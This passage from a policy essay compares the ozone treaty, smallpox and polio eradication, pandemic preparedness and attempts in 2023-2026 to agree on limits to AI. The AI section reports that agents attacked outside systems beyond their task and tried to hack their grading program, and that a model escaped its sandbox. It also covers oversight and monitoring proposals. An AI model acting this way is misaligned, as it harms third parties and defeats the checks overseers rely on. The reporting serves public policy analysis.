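DuPont still wanted to move slowly, preferably over 20 to 30 years. It did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, when a scientific panel confirmed that they were destroying ozone. In January 1990, DuPont testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a database of industry warnings about regulation. Rich countries completed most of their phase-out by the end of 1995, and the switch cost less than the government had expected.

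ICI came to see the same opportunity in substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. European governments had also seen stronger scientific evidence by then, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to ICI.

### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

A common explanation is that the treaty was easy to agree on because substitutes already existed. Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had made significant progress on them by 1986. If so, the treaty required little that industry was not about to do anyway, as Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements would predict.

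Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mention any of 14 chemicals that experts considered the best replacements for CFCs. She compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The two groups followed similar trends before 1987. Afterwards, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of chemicals, gives an increase of 135 percent.

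Dugoua found that patent filings on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987. If companies had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable, they should have rushed to file in the first months, before a rival could. Firms that had never patented anything on these chemicals before 1988 filed 43 percent of the later patents.

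The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. The 1988 confirmation that CFCs were to blame came only six months after the treaty and would have encouraged research by itself. Dugoua tried to rule out consumer pressure by looking at substitutes for industrial uses that shoppers never see, and patents on nearly all of these rose sharply too. But companies may also have expected the United States to restrict CFCs without a treaty. Her estimate includes the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented the treaty, not just the 1987 agreement.

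DuPont's statements help reconcile the two accounts. By 1986 it had identified several possible substitutes, but it thought that it would take about five years to bring them to market in volume and that companies had no reason to try. In March 1988 its officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away. The industry knew which chemicals to work on, but not how to make them cheaply or whether they were safe.

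This makes the modest first target more important. A complete ban was not feasible in 1987, but a 50 percent cut was acceptable because companies could achieve much of it by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. The cut also convinced companies that the market for CFCs would shrink, and their research then made a complete ban affordable.

### Recovery, and a leak from eastern China

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. The chemicals already in the air will take much longer to disappear, because some last for a century. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

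Developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010. But in 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once a standard ingredient in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of the gas, and researchers used these readings and wind patterns to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

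The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level. The free riders were companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain by protecting them once other countries could see what was happening.

### The 2016 Kigali amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, the members agreed to cut HFCs too, by 80 to 85 percent over about three decades. If they succeed, they could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

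More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment, including China, India and the United States. In 2026 most rich countries have to keep their HFC consumption at least 40 percent below their starting level. China and most other developing countries have had to hold theirs steady since 2024, and India and several Gulf states must do so from 2028. The deep cuts are still to come. A ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment starts only in 2033, so most countries joined long before the ban could hurt them.

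American producers again supported the rules. In 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan law to phase down HFCs after chemical companies that sold the replacements lobbied for it.

### What climate change lacks

The ozone treaty had helped the climate even before Kigali, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a study which found that the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. But carbon dioxide is a much harder problem than CFCs or HFCs.

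If Bilal and Känzig's high estimates of climate damage are right, the United States would also gain by cutting most of its carbon emissions alone, though the return would be less than $65 per dollar spent. So the gain from acting alone may not be the main difference between the ozone and climate problems. Another difference is that ozone loss harms every country, while a little warming might benefit a few.

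Oil producers have much more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could give up a product that earned 2 percent of its revenue and sell the replacement to the same customers. An oil company that gave up oil would lose most of its business, and it has no special advantage in making solar panels. Some governments depend on oil for most of their income. A fund that fully compensated them would have to be far larger than the one that paid for new refrigerants.

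Carbon emissions also come from a much wider range of activities than CFC emissions did. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, criticised Sunstein's comparison for giving this too little weight. Companies could replace CFCs with a fairly small set of chemicals and keep making refrigerators, whereas replacing fossil fuels means changing power stations, vehicles, heating and heavy industry.

A trade ban would be harder to enforce in a climate treaty than in the ozone treaty. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but steel made with coal looks the same as steel made with clean power. The ozone treaty's members considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and dropped the idea because experts thought it impractical. A climate treaty would have to rely on such rules about how goods are made, as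 the European border charge already does.

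## Smallpox eradication and preparing for pandemics

Smallpox is the only human disease that the world has eradicated. It was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it. The last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign cost very little and, as with the ozone layer, the United States would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill. Yet the campaign was short of money almost until the end.

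### What the campaign cost

Eradicating smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Countries that still had the disease paid $200 million of this, and foreign donors paid $98 million. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, put the benefit at $1.35 billion a year, because people no longer catch smallpox or need vaccinating against it. Discounted at 3 percent a year, these benefits are worth $45 billion in total, about 450 times what the donors paid.

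Barrett counts only the donors' money as the extra cost of eradicating smallpox instead of controlling it. Dividing by the full $300 million gives a ratio of 150 to 1. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) had earlier estimated about 90 to 1.

About a third of the foreign money came from WHO's regular budget, which its members fund through dues. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) lists the other contributions, including $25 million from the United States, $15.7 million from Sweden, $8.8 million from the Soviet Union, $1 million from Britain and half a million from West Germany. France is not on the list.

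The Soviet figure is probably too low. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, compared with 190 million from the United States. The accounts value donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, but industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to make a thousand doses. At that cost, the Soviet doses would be worth $42 million to $56 million, although some were donated before 1967.

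Olson expected the member with the largest stake to carry most of the burden. The United States did give the most money, but Sweden gave about 16 times as much per person.

### Why the money ran short

Barrett estimates that smallpox eradication saves the United States $150 million a year in vaccination costs, worth about $5 billion in total. The United States could have paid the donors' entire share of the eradication costs and received 50 times as much in return. But in the first seven years of the eradication effort, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

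By February 1976, the only known smallpox cases were in Ethiopia. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, wrote that the money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. The campaign needed $1.56 million that year from outside WHO's regular budget and had expected only $345,000. The shortfall was about $1.2 million, an amount that eradication would save the United States every three days.

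In theory, free riding should not have threatened the funding, because the United States gained enough from eradication to pay for it alone (Barrett, 2007, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*). Barrett offers two likely explanations for the shortage. The United States may have held back because it hoped other countries would contribute and thought it fair that they should. The gains were also spread across many people in each country. A saving of $150 million a year came to about 70 cents per American, so although nobody opposed eradication, people had little reason to lobby for it.

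Fenner and colleagues add that many governments doubted eradication was possible because WHO's earlier campaign against malaria had failed. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave nothing after 1972 because it had decided not to support another eradication attempt. These doubts were reasonable in 1967 but much less so in 1976. But the United States had ended routine childhood vaccination in 1972, so it was getting part of the savings before the last cases were gone.

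WHO's own structure made the shortage worse. In 1970 its office for the Americas had $569,000 a year for smallpox and could usefully spend $300,000 at most. Henderson asked WHO to move some of the money to Asia and Africa, where the need was greater. The regional director agreed with the figures but wanted money for malaria in return, and WHO left the budget as it was. A few years later WHO cut its smallpox allocations by 29 percent while asking donors for more money.

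Some of the money came for reasons unrelated to the savings. According to Bunk, a history site, President Lyndon Johnson backed eradication in 1965 partly to repair America's image in developing countries during the Vietnam War.

### One country can keep a disease alive

Eradication follows the weakest-effort rule, for reasons that *Global Disease Eradication* sets out. Suppose one infected person would infect *R*₀ others if nobody were immune. A country gets rid of the disease once the immune share of its population reaches

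1 − 1/*R*₀

For polio, *R*₀ is about 6, so a country has to immunise 83 percent of its people. If 99 countries manage this and the hundredth reaches only 70 percent, each case there still infects 1.8 other people on average. The disease survives, and the other 99 have to keep vaccinating in case it returns.

Whether the last country with a disease eliminates it depends on that country's own costs and gains. Imagine that each of 100 countries spends $10 million a year on vaccination as long as the disease exists anywhere. At a discount rate of 3 percent, ending that expense permanently is worth $333 million to each country. If eliminating the disease would cost the last country $500 million, it will refuse, even though the world would gain 67 times that amount.

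But any one of the other countries could pay the missing $167 million and still come out $167 million ahead. So under the weakest-effort rule, rich countries have a selfish reason to help poor ones. Each would still rather another country paid, and while they wait, they all keep spending $10 million a year.

Smallpox was easier than this example because most of the countries that still had it wanted to eliminate it. India gained about as much each year from eradication as the United States did, and eliminating the disease cost India only about $17 million extra. India had tried before and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill, which foreigners could supply. Sweden gave more than $9 million for the work in India between 1974 and 1976.

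*Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that smallpox was mild in Ethiopia and that famine was a much bigger problem there. The United States therefore had more to gain from eradication than Ethiopia did. It spent nearly $2 million on leasing helicopters for the Ethiopian campaign and contributed another $3 million in 1976 and 1977.

The donors who paid to stop the last outbreaks of smallpox made the whole yearly saving permanent. Helping another country cut its carbon emissions doesn't bring a donor that kind of reward, because cutting any single tonne doesn't end the problem.

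### Why polio has lasted longer

The same rule applies to polio, but the campaign to eradicate it is 26 years behind the 2000 deadline that WHO's members set in 1988. Pakistan's cases fell from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025, with 6 recorded by early October 2026 (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*). Wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*). Afghan officials blame the increase on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

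Part of the reason is biological. Only about 1 in 200 polio infections causes paralysis, according to *The potential impact of immunization campaign budget re-allocation on global eradication*. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases worldwide this year, which suggests nearly 10,000 infections, most of them unnoticed. Smallpox caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

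The live polio vaccine can also mutate and start outbreaks where too few people are immune. *Challenges to global measles eradication* argues that measles would be easier to eradicate than polio, citing both the hidden infections and the vaccine virus. Countries would eventually have to stop using the live vaccine at the same time, because a country that kept using it could spread the virus to neighbours that had stopped.

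This also weakens the financial case for eradicating polio. Barrett estimated in 2004 that eradication would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States, but only if vaccination ended. Rich countries now mostly use an inactivated vaccine, which can't cause outbreaks, and many may keep using it for years after the last case. They would then gain less from paying for the final stage of eradication.

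Money was not the main obstacle for much of the polio campaign. Rotary International, a network of service clubs, has donated to the campaign and pressed governments to contribute, so polio had the organised supporters that smallpox lacked. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) records a budget of $786 million for 2026. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly what foreign donors spent on smallpox in 13 years.

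The harder problem in eradicating polio has been reaching every child. In 2003, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. Militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan. Foreign donors can pay for vaccine and vehicles but have little influence over these obstacles.

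The Global Polio Eradication Initiative also expected to cut its budget by 30 percent in 2026, mainly because the United States, Germany, Britain and others were reducing foreign aid (Al-Monitor, 2025). In December 2025, governments and foundations pledged $1.9 billion, which reduced the initiative's funding gap up to 2029 from $1.7 billion to $440 million (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *Global Leaders pledge US$ 1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi to End Polio*, 2025). Cuts are risky at this stage because polio can return to places that have already eliminated it.

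### Fifteen billion dollars a year

Preparing for pandemics also looks very cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. In January 2022, the IMF estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021. In July 2021, a panel set up by the G20 recommended that governments spend an extra $15 billion a year, about 0.015 percent of world output, on international preparedness, with $10 billion of it going through a new fund.

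If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 happens once every 50 years, the average loss is $276 billion a year. The $15 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by at least 5.5 percent. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it also suffers a quarter of the loss, it would gain by paying the entire $15 billion as long as the spending reduced the loss by at least 22 percent.

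Nobody knows how large the reduction would be. The Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' preparedness, put the United States first in 2019, yet the country then had more Covid-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. Laboratories and plans are of limited use if a government reacts slowly or people don't trust its advice. But the required reduction is only 5.5 percent.

What governments have given is far below what the panel asked for.

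| | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Extra spending the G20 panel recommended** | $15 billion every year |
| **Pledges to the Pandemic Fund, 2022 to 2024** | About $3 billion in total |
| **Grants awarded in the fund's first two rounds, 2023 and 2024** | $885 million in total |

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Its first two rounds of grants would cover about three weeks of the spending the panel wanted. That comparison is a little unfair, because governments also finance preparedness through WHO, vaccine research and direct aid. The largest new pledge to the fund in 2024 was up to $667 million from the United States, and it depended on Congress.

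Spotting outbreaks follows the weakest-effort rule, because a new virus can spread from any country that fails to notice it. Developing a vaccine follows the best-effort rule, because one good vaccine can serve everybody. Rich countries therefore have selfish reasons to pay for both. But preparedness never ends, so donors to the Pandemic Fund would have to pay every year, whereas donors to the smallpox campaign could stop once the disease was eradicated.

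### Little reward for prevention

Free riding helps explain why governments give so little for surveillance abroad, but it is a less convincing explanation for neglect at home, where a government's own citizens receive much of the benefit. In August 2025, the American health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, even though Americans would be among the first to benefit from a faster vaccine. The department said that the vaccines didn't protect well against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed.

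Elections may explain some of the neglect. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

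Their study covers natural disasters in one country, but the same incentives probably apply to pandemics. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 1 in 50 each year, the chance of one during a four-year term is only about 8 percent. A government that spends money on preparations will usually face the next election before a severe pandemic has tested them. If the preparations stop an outbreak early, voters may never know how bad it could have been.

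Attention and pressure on governments also fade as the last pandemic recedes. The G20 panel reported while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. By September 2026, one of the original negotiators of a new pandemic treaty was warning against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

Fading attention and free riding need different remedies. A treaty that made every country pay its share would deal with free riding, but a government that expects no credit from its voters may not want to sign one. Long-term funding that doesn't need a yearly vote would help more with fading attention.

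### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none against, and 11 had abstained. It doesn't bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and vaccines, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

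The agreement would require members to make plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and encourage companies to share technology on agreed terms. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. It also has no penalties for countries that break it, so much of it resembles the broad but shallow commitments of the Paris Agreement.

The most demanding part would have each participating drug manufacturer give WHO access to about 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as it made them during a pandemic. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, companies would get quick access to virus samples and genetic sequences. The annex has to specify how this exchange works.

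Developing countries have reason to doubt that they would get what they are promised in return. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, when many rich countries were already giving third doses. When South Africa alerted the world to the Omicron variant that November, other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

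Suppose reporting an outbreak early would cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism, and the country has been promised vaccines worth $300 million to it in return. Reporting makes sense only if the country thinks it has a better than one in three chance of receiving the vaccines. It can't take back the virus's genetic sequence after sharing it, so it then has little power to make anyone keep the promise. The side payments in the American climate bill had the same weakness.

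More than 80 countries therefore proposed standard contracts in December 2025 under which companies would commit to sharing benefits when they get access to a virus (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The European Union and other industrialised countries objected that imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research would slow that research, burden small companies and encourage users to get samples some other way. If companies did so, developing countries would have no contracts to enforce.

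The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In July, African countries and the EU each proposed a system. Both include legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. The African plan would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide, while the EU's would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. The two sides also disagree over whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate the details later.

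When talks resumed in September, developing countries again insisted on binding contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). That round ended without consensus, but positions were moving closer, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Countries still aim to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

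This dispute is partly about who pays, but distrust makes it harder to settle. Countries that want both fast sharing and fair access could still fail to agree because each side expects the other to take what it needs and then do less than it promised. More money for the Pandemic Fund wouldn't fix that distrust, but it might help if companies and governments kept smaller promises for a few years.

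The United States took no part in the final agreement. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he blamed WHO for mishandling Covid-19 and complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its much larger population. The complaint about China resembles Barrett's explanation for the shortage of smallpox money, in which a country objects to paying more than others even though it would gain by paying the whole bill.

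The withdrawal deprived WHO of its largest government donor and also weakens the promise of vaccines. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but in a pandemic the American government would have no obligations under the agreement and could keep the company's doses in the country.

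## Attempts to agree on limits to AI, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers think AI could do as much harm as the worst pandemic, or far more. People might use it to make biological weapons or to attack power grids and banks. AI systems might also pursue goals that nobody gave them and escape human control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such harm is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 2,778 AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent, but more than a third of the researchers said 10 percent or more.

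In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier to sign.

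### Company leaders call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for slower progress and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had started to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

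He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

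Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models because an unreleased one had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own failures, and its competitors didn't have to stop.

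On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor also checks it, and a committee of independent board members oversees all of them. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

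The accord doesn't limit what companies may build or how fast. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

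Two more proposals came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

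| | Limit on AI itself | Who would check | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No |
| **Amodei's outline** | Speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall | Auditors, and evaluators inside each company | Yes, if it became law |
| **Altman and Brockman's proposal** | Limit on ability relative to people | Not specified | No penalty specified |

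In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). It will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If a company produced such a model every three months, a 14-day wait each time would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent.

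None of these leaders wants to stop. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI also wants international standards, but *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. Such a system could lead to the self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow down. Some critics want stronger measures than either company. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

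### A limit based on predicting text

A common limit on AI requires an agreed way to measure models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, after pretraining (the first stage of training).

In pretraining, a model reads huge amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

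Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the average loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when people are testing them. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out.

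OpenAI published its own scores to start the process. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on pretraining loss.

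His first objection is that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and is rewarded for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI's older models.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
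|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| **GPT-4.5 and o3** | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Second, a company could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

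The scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.71 and 0.50. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so this method would make its models look closer to any limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

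A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that models anyone can download improve 52 percent as fast when their perplexity stays the same as the best such models do overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

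Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies' chief scientists therefore agree on more than it might seem. But neither list of measures will help much unless somebody outside the companies can check the results.

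### Why slowing down together may be illegal

An AI company can legally slow its own development, but if it agrees with competitors to slow down, it might break the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. The classic example is a cartel that limits production to raise prices, and a court could see an agreement to hold back better products as similar.

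Safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law for an agreement to limit AI. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that a group can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because that is for Congress to decide. Courts are more lenient towards joint research and technical standards, so AI companies could probably defend a shared safety test more easily than a shared limit on progress.

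On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as Musk's xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

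The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect that kind of lobbying, even when competitors do it together.

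A favourable reply to an essay is weak evidence of a deal, especially since nobody had named a limit or a date. But the suit could discourage companies from making a real deal, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $3.6 billion.

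Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his September essay, asked the American government to mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies could start work without an exemption or a new law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

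Guidance might be enough for talks about tests and incidents, but companies would want firmer assurance before agreeing to delay a product. Companies can reduce the risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that laboratories could adopt individually, with each promising to respect the same limits. But if they negotiated those limits together first, a court might still treat their separate promises as an agreement.

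### Summits and a hotline

Governments have held a series of summits on AI. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

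Safety then became less prominent at the summits. The first was the AI Safety Summit, but the one in Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit and the one in New Delhi a year later was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

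Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present and thinks serious rules may come only after a crisis. It argues that the two leading powers have different objections. The United States hosts most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to let a treaty restrict them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods.

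China says it supports international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing's stated concern is therefore partly about access to AI, and many developing countries share that concern. Chatham House says they depend on American or Chinese technology and often care more about getting it than regulating it.

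The United States and China have made a few narrow agreements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. A hotline may help both governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

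Campaigners have proposed much more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline governments will almost certainly miss. Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model and enforce the limit by tracking AI chips. The institute acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for it.

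The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on how capable AI may become.

### American and European law

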